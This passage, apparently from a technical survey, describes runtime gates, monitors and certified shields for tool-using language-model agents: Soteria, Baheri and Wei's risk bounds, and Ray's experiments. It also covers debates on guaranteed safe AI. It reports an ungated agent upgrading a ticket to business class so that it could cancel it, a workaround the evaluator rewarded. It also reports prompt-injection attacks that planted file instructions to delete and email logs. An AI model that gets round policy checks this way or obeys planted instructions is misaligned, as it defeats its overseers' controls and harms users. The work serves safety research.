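Most of these repairs concern applicability preconditions. A robot can't open a fridge it isn't near, so adding a step to walk there is harmless and useful. Safety preconditions require more care. For `delete(thesis.doc)`, a program could reasonably insert `back_up(thesis.doc)`. But if a refund needs a supervisor's approval, the program must not insert a step that grants it. A developer therefore has to list the actions that repairs may use, and the gate has to check each inserted action like any other call.

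### Soteria: checking the whole plan first

In Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, the agent writes a plan. Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifies the plan against the tools' contracts, which cover their inputs and results, and against the policy rules on the sequence of calls. In their example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The agent must check that the passenger has not flown any of the flights, and for simplicity the example allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking.

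Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure. Moving to the next stage can involve one call, and a condition called a guard decides which branch to take. A language model might propose this plan:

| Stage | Call | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | Get the reservation | `CHECK_AGE` |
| `CHECK_AGE` | Calculate the hours since booking | `CHECK_RULES` |
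| `CHECK_RULES` | None | `DO_CANCEL` if hours ≤ 24, otherwise `NOT_PERMITTED` |
| `DO_CANCEL` | Cancel the reservation | `DONE` |

The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown. To find such errors, Soteria works out Σ(s), a formula for everything the plan guarantees when it reaches stage s. This formula combines the guards on the way to s with the guarantees of the tools already called. The program verifier Dafny then checks three things.

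- **Contracts.** Every call must have valid inputs. If the plan makes a call at stage s under guard g, and P is the tool's precondition, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P.
- **Progress.** The agent must be able to reach every stage, and must always have a way to continue. The second condition is Σ(s) → (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ), where g₁ to gₙ are the guards at s. If the guards were "hours < 24" and "hours > 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent with no next stage.
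- **Policy.** Every path through the plan must satisfy the rules. The verifier keeps an imaginary log of calls along each path. At each final stage, it requires that every cancellation in the log follow a successful flown check on the same reservation. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no flown check, so verification fails.

Soteria sends the error back to the language model, which can add the missing stage and try again, up to eight times in the main experiments. The model can also reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds, which keeps plans short. In one comparison using GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans and 38 of 60 passed without them.

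Verifying the plan can also help with Ana's problem. A developer could require that every path end with Ana holding either her old reservation or a new one. The verifier would then reject a plan in which the agent cancels the old reservation before finding out whether it can pay for the new one. The check depends on the contracts being right. For example, they must allow for another customer taking the last seat between the search and the booking.

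Soteria's monitor also tests each call by provisionally adding it to the record of the run, because the agent may depart from a verified plan and some plans never pass every check. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown check, the monitor blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call. The agent also receives a worklist, a flowchart of the remaining steps that shrinks as results arrive. It may deviate from the worklist as long as its calls follow the rules. A strict mode permits only the calls in the plan, but it would block a harmless lookup of another reservation that the same customer asked about.

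### What Soteria gained and lost

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. They used four models and four baselines: no gate, a language model as judge (NeMo Guardrails), AgentSpec, and the monitor Agent Behavioral Contracts. "Success" in the table means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. Every task completed with Soteria counts as a success because Soteria allowed no violations.

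| Tasks and model | Completed, no gate | Success, best baseline | Success, Soteria | Cost per task in US cents, no gate → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 50% | 60% | 3.1 → 12.5 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 36% | 62% | 2.0 → 13.4 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 70% | 7.6 → 13.2 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 56% | 88% | 31.8 → 79.6 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27% | 20% | 35% | 3.6 → 15.4 |
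| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 39% | 46% | 3.1 → 13.2 |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 32% | 56% | 7.4 → 19.5 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 47% | 90% | 37.0 → 64.0 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 2% | 12% | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 2% | 16% | 21.2 → 3.7 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 5% | 9% | 34.1 → 8.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 12% | 19% | 97.2 → 43.1 |

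Soteria has the highest success rate in every row, but these are single runs. Its lead was less clear over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts at each plan. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 35.2% without a gate.

On Toolathlon, two models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a gate. Opus finished 13 of the 43 tasks without the gate, but broke a rule in eight of them. With Soteria, it finished eight, all within the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rules. Some rules, such as the ban on deleting resources in production, prevent real damage. Others require the agent to list a folder before writing a file or to read the file back afterwards. An agent that skips such a step may still do the job well, so part of the apparent gain in success comes from counting harmless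 shortcuts as failures.

The conversational tasks cost more because Soteria makes a new plan whenever the customer replies. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and that plan saved more than it cost.

To find out which part of the system mattered, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
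|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The monitor made the largest difference, while verification alone added little. With Gemini, adding the monitor eliminated the violations, and the share of tasks completed by any means stayed at 62%. The agent apparently found permitted ways to do what it had previously done by breaking rules. The experiment didn't test the same monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan contributed to these recoveries.

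### Whether gates make agents less useful

The baselines in He and colleagues' study are some of the best evidence that gates can make agents less useful. Opus succeeded on 46.5% of the retail tasks without a gate, but on 38.6%, 37.7% and 29.8% with the three gates that offered no plan. Haiku also did worse with all three, on both the airline and the retail tasks. These gates prevented more successes than they produced, even though a completed task with a violation already counted as a failure.

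Blocking calls doesn't always reduce task completion. Completion stayed about the same when Sankar and colleagues tested explanations, Hong and colleagues' checks did not reduce it, and both MENTOR and Soteria usually increased success. Whether completion falls seems to depend largely on whether there is a permitted way to do the task and whether the agent can find it. The DTap agents had no permitted way to make changes, so they couldn't complete most of their tasks. When a permitted way exists, suggesting the next call appears to work better than a refusal alone.

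Part of the benefit from MENTOR and Soteria also has little to do with blocking. Opus often failed at retail tasks because it never made the exchange or refund, and Soteria's plan specified when to make it. A developer could give the agent the same plan without a gate. A fair test of whether a gate reduces completion would compare an agent that has only the plan with one that has both the plan and the gate. The last two rows of the ablation come close to this comparison, and the gate didn't reduce completion there.

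Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests. They probably know more procedures and recover better from an unexplained refusal, so the advantage of advice and verified plans may now be smaller. A more capable agent may also be better at finding unsafe routes that the rules don't cover, and none of these experiments measured that.

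## Testing the gate and stating the guarantee

A test that uses the gate's own rules can't detect unsafe routes that those rules allow. Soteria's perfect conformance score has this limit. No run broke any of the 98 formulas that He and colleagues used for their three benchmarks, but the monitor used the same formulas to decide which calls to block, so any other score would have revealed a bug in the monitor.

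### What a conformance score leaves out

A language model drafted many of the formulas, and the researchers checked them against each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. Later, while auditing the results, they corrected some formulas and added missing ones. Revising the formulas at that stage is sensible when building a product, but it makes the score less informative as a test, because the researchers could fix mistakes that showed up in the results, and any mistake nobody noticed would have left the score at 100%.

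One example from He and colleagues suggests what such a mistake could look like. An airline customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An agent without a gate upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. They call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark's evaluator gave the run full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome. Soteria would have blocked the cancellations, but only because the agent had not checked whether the passenger had already flown. Its eligibility formula accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class, so it would apparently have allowed the cancellations if the agent had upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and made the missing check.

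MENTOR's scores come from evaluators supplied with the benchmarks, and the scores stay below 100% on a measure that also counts task completion. This is a more independent test, although Anand and colleagues themselves created MANTRA, the benchmark behind most of the scores. They also found that outside evaluators can be wrong. In the hospital tasks described earlier, the scorer ignored incorrect arguments, and the practice version of `registerPatient` hid the errors by returning the correct stored answer whatever it received. Blocking the incorrect registrations with a gate would not have raised the score. They found the faults by reading the runs and left the benchmark out of their main results.

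### Testing against what happened

A tester can check the file rule without using the gate's predicates. Before each run, the tester copies a real disk and its backup store and records a fingerprint of every file. After the run, a separate program tries to recover each file from the disk or the backup store and compares its fingerprint with the recorded one. Except for files the agent was supposed to change, any file the program can't recover counts as lost, whether the agent used `delete`, `mv`, a script or a junction.

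The tester then looks for the cause of each loss. The rule may have allowed it, the model may have omitted an effect, the state may have been wrong, or the call may have bypassed the gate. Each cause needs a different repair. A conformance score will not show any of them if the evaluator uses the gate's own rules and records.

The same setup can measure false blocks. The tester restores the disk to its state just before a refused call, runs the call and checks whether any file has become unrecoverable. If none has, the refusal was probably a false block. However, some calls do harm only later. For example, after a file is deleted, running `mirror` can erase its backup.

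People who did not write the rules should write the test cases, working from the policy rather than the formulas. In some cases, another program should change files during the run, since the simplest proofs assume that nothing else changes them. If the gate's developers correct a rule after seeing a failure, they need new cases to measure the corrected gate.

Even a good test gives only a statistical result. If n independent runs produce no loss, the tester can be 95% confident that the loss rate for similar runs is below

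1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. So 150 clean runs rule out rates above 2%, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%. An attacker will look for runs that are not similar, and a new language model may behave differently from the one the tester used.

### A bound that covers every agent

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use logs to bound the risk from any agent behind a shield. Their shield lists the types of call that it permits in each abstract state. The bound applies to the probability of irreversible harm within T calls, and it rests on four assumptions:

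- Once the predicates and the next call are known, the rest of the transcript gives no further help in predicting the result. Mathematicians call this the Markov property.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that reaches a harmful state stays there.
- The agent can always stop safely by handing control to a person. This would fail for the agent that had one day left to restore a film.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.

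The developer must also list the possible results of each call in each state. Including an impossible result only loosens the bound, but leaving out a possible one voids the guarantee, as with the shields discussed earlier. The developer then takes the probabilities of these results from the logs.

Take `move_to_cloud(f)`, and suppose it has three possible results: the file is uploaded, it stays on the disk, or it is lost. In 1,000 logged calls, 980 files were uploaded, 20 stayed on the disk and none was lost. The estimated risk of loss is zero, but the true risk could be higher. Baheri and Wei therefore consider every probability distribution within a certain distance of the estimate, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The radius for a state and call is

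β = √((2/n₀) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where n₀ is the number of samples, k the number of possible results, R the number of state–call pairs (rows) and δ the accepted chance that any of the R sets misses the truth. With 1,000 samples, 3 results, 50 rows and δ = 0.05,

β = √(0.002 × ln(6 × 50/0.05)) = √(0.002 × 8.70) ≈ 0.13.

This distance double-counts probability moved from one result to another, so up to 6.6 percentage points can move. In the worst distribution consistent with the logs, 6.6% of uploads lose the file.

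The developer has to fix n₀ before looking at the logs. An agent chooses its calls partly based on earlier results, so how often a call appears in the logs depends on how those calls went. The method uses the first n₀ results for each row and discards the rest. If a row has fewer than n₀ results, the method allows every distribution over its listed results, including one that makes loss certain.

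A calculation called robust value iteration combines the steps. Let V̄ₖ(s) be the bound on the risk when the agent is in state s and has k calls left. It is 1 in harmful states and 0 after a safe stop. In every other state, V̄₀(s) = 0 and

V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s,a), of Σ q(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′),

where C(s,a) is the set of distributions that the logs can't rule out. The calculation therefore assumes the worst permitted call and the worst plausible probabilities at every step. For one upload, the bound is 6.6%. If the agent can go on to another file after each call, the bound for 20 uploads is 1 − 0.934²⁰, or about 74%, although the logs contain no loss.

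The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V̄ is at least as large as the true risk for every agent that makes only permitted calls. The proof goes one step at a time. The true distribution is in C(s,a), so the worst distribution in that set is at least as bad, and no agent can choose a permitted call worse than the one used in the calculation. A company can therefore replace the language model without collecting new logs. It can also use the same logs to choose which calls the shield forbids, because the sets C(s,a) don't depend on the shield. Baheri and Wei's method forbids calls one at a time, preferring those that reduce the risk most while interfering least with the task, until the bound is within the chosen limit.

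Bounding the risk of a rare harm takes many samples. The formula needs more than four million loss-free samples to bring the bound for a single upload down to 0.1%. It is usually better to change the tool so that it deletes the local file only after confirming the upload. If the developer can then justify removing "lost" from the list of results, this row adds no risk to the bound.

The Markov assumption will rarely hold exactly. For example, `backed_up(f)` may be true of two files, but one backup may be on an old drive that fails more often. Let η be the largest distance between the result distributions of two histories that have the same state in the model. Baheri and Wei show that the risk bound then rises by at most Tη/2, since each of the T steps can shift up to η/2 of probability towards harm. With T = 20 and η = 0.01, a shift of half a percentage point per step can add ten percentage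 points to the bound, which is more than many developers would accept as the total risk.

### Four experiments

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with a dangerous block in the middle. They built the grid themselves, so they could compare the bound with the exact risk. From 12,000 logged runs, the method produced a shield with a certified risk of at most 7.2%, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that chose the worst permitted moves reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The bound for this shield would have been 18.9% with 3,000 logged runs and 2.3% with 120,000. The shield was cautious and forbade 50.5% of the available moves, compared with 25.5% if it could have used the discarded samples.

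A 95% confidence level describes how often the bound should hold across repeated sets of logs, so the second experiment drew 100 new sets at each of two sizes. For all 200 sets, the true risk was below both the bound and the 10% limit.

The third experiment was closer to a real agent. In a simulated file system, the agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. It could do harm by two routes. It could gain write access to production before confirmation and then write or delete there, or it could delete a file elsewhere and then send data out. Five methods built shields from the logs of 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent that never took either route.

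| Method | Certified risk | Risk with the worst permitted agent | State–call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certify only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid calls seen fewer than 10 times in a state | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

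A careful agent completed 99% of tasks behind each shield. The first row shows the danger of taking clean logs as evidence of safety. Baheri and Wei's method blocked the harmful routes because it treats any listed result as possible for a call that never appears in the logs. It needs no examples of the harm, but the developer still has to know that the harm is possible. A hazard missing from both the logs and the lists would get past this shield too.

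The researchers then put seven agents behind one such shield: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two randomness settings. Each agent did 150 runs, and in 39 of these a file contained planted instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of each agent's runs ended in harm. With the shield, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm, so with 95% confidence each agent's harm rate is at most 2% and the average rate is at most 0.29%. For the largest model, 31 of the 39 attacks succeeded without the shield. The shield blocked only the planted deletions, and the model's task success stayed at 55.3%.

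These results confirm that the software works as the theorem predicts. They are weaker evidence about real systems, because the researchers designed the simulation, its predicates and its definition of harm together.

The fourth experiment used a statistical test of the Markov assumption, checking whether the next state still depended on the previous one when the current state and call were known. The test found no dependence in any of 160 grid rows or 15 file-system rows. When the researchers removed the predicate for confirmation, 4 of the 7 rows that could be tested failed. Such a test can expose a missing predicate, but passing it doesn't prove the predicates are sufficient, because it covers only situations in the logs and one kind of dependence. A developer who adds a predicate after a failed test needs separate logs for the certificate.

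### Why logs without a gate can mislead

Ray proves that data collected without a gate may not predict how an agent behaves with one. Suppose two agents each make two proposals, and the first is harmful 20% of the time. Both agents always make a harmless second proposal if the first is allowed, so they produce identical logs without a gate. If a gate blocks the first proposal, agent A still makes a harmless second proposal, but agent B makes a harmful one half the time.

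Suppose the gate's judge gives every proposal the same score, so the scores don't distinguish harmful proposals from harmless ones. To prevent all harm, the gate must block the first proposal from each agent, and also the second from B. On average, it then blocks 0.8 harmless proposals per run with A and 1.3 with B. The original logs and scores are the same for both agents, so no analysis of them can determine which average to expect.

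Ray also ran an agent with and without gates on tasks that contained attacks. In 949 runs per condition, a gate with a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A gate with a larger judge blocked 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate and 22 succeeded only with it. For the smaller judge, the numbers were 34 and 5. Ray says the attacks that succeeded only with a gate prove that blocking changes what agents do, but ordinary variation between runs might explain some of them.

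The bound from Baheri and Wei avoids this problem for safety, because it covers every sequence of permitted calls, including those an agent tries only after a refusal. It doesn't predict how useful the agent will be. In their simulation, one small model completed 3.3% of tasks without the shield and 38.7% with it, an increase that couldn't have been derived from the original logs. The model improved because a refusal made it go back for the confirmation it had skipped.

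Developers therefore have to rerun the agent with the gate in place. Ray asks them to report whether the agent is told about refusals, along with the rates of missed violations and false blocks at the setting they will use. They should also name the rule language and the data the gate treats as trusted. If they claim a statistical certificate, they should describe the examples it is based on and how much attacker manipulation it can withstand.

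### Can anyone trust the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach for AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The world model only has to cover future effects relevant to the specification, but it should cover all of them and, if feasible, err on the side of including too many. Ray counts runtime gates for agents as instances of this programme.

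The main objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, which is harder than the proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach hasn't solved the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that people spend the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong.

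Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that no DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that nobody can use it to make smallpox, and no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash. Dickson argues that such proofs would be very valuable, so some should already exist if they were remotely practical. Dickson also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive such proofs.

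The DNA example is less decisive than it appears. A machine could accept only sequences on a list that a safety board has approved. A proof would then have to show that the machine's software and hardware prevent it from making anything else, while the board would still make the biological judgement. This is similar to replacing "contains personal data" with a list of approved recipients. The guarantee is narrower, and the machine would refuse harmless sequences that nobody has reviewed.

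An author of the original proposal replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the comments, one critic called it "risible" to claim that sound models could be feasible without being too cautious to be useful. The critic supported monitoring for anomalies but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

That last point seems wrong for the guarantees discussed here, because they all depend on assumptions. Monitoring can detect when an assumption no longer holds, for example when a backup store loses a copy it was supposed to keep. As with shields, the doubts about world models are well founded for an agent with an unrestricted shell but weaker for one with a few narrow tools. Threat modelling is the best way to find results missing from the world model's lists, so it is not really an alternative to a world model.

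### A template for the guarantee

Users need a guarantee to be stated together with the assumptions it depends on. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, write safety claims for agents as contracts with an assumption, a guarantee, and the probability that a run which satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. If a system needs three guarantees and each holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold with a probability of at least 97%, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to estimate these probabilities from runs that aren't independent, how to keep contracts valid as the deployment changes, and how to extend them to systems of several agents.

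For a gate, the statement could have this form:

*As long as [assumptions] hold, no agent that acts through [this version of the gate] can cause [harm] within [scope], except with probability at most [limit].*

Here it is for `delete(f)`, where an agent has a shell on a computer and the user wants to keep the files in one protected folder.

| Part | Entry for `delete(f)` |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | For 30 days after the agent deletes a file from the protected folder, the user can restore the version that was deleted. |
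| Scope | Any language model, any number of calls, and any instructions, including an attacker's. |
| What the gate does | It locks f, places a 30-day hold on the backup, restores the backup to a temporary folder, compares it with f byte by byte, and deletes f only if they match. |
| Assumption about routing | The agent's account cannot write to the protected folder, the backup store or the gate, so `delete` is its only way to remove a protected file. |
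| Assumption about effects | `delete(f)` removes exactly one ordinary file. It rejects folders, links and junctions. |
| Assumption about the state | Nothing can change f between the comparison and the deletion. |
| Assumption about the environment | The backup store is on separate hardware, nobody can cancel a hold, and the copy and its encryption key remain usable for the 30 days. |
| Probability | Zero, if every assumption holds. The developer reports any measured failure rate of the backup store separately. |
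| Test evidence | For example, no losses in 3,000 runs designed by outside testers, which bounds the rate for similar runs at 0.1% with 95% confidence. The developer also reports the share of harmless deletions that the gate refused. |
| Not covered | Whether the user wanted the file deleted, leaks of its contents, files outside the protected folder, and anything after 30 days. |
| When the guarantee lapses | After any change to the tools, permissions, file system or backup store, until someone has reviewed the assumptions again. If monitoring finds that an assumption is false, the gate refuses all deletions and alerts the user. |
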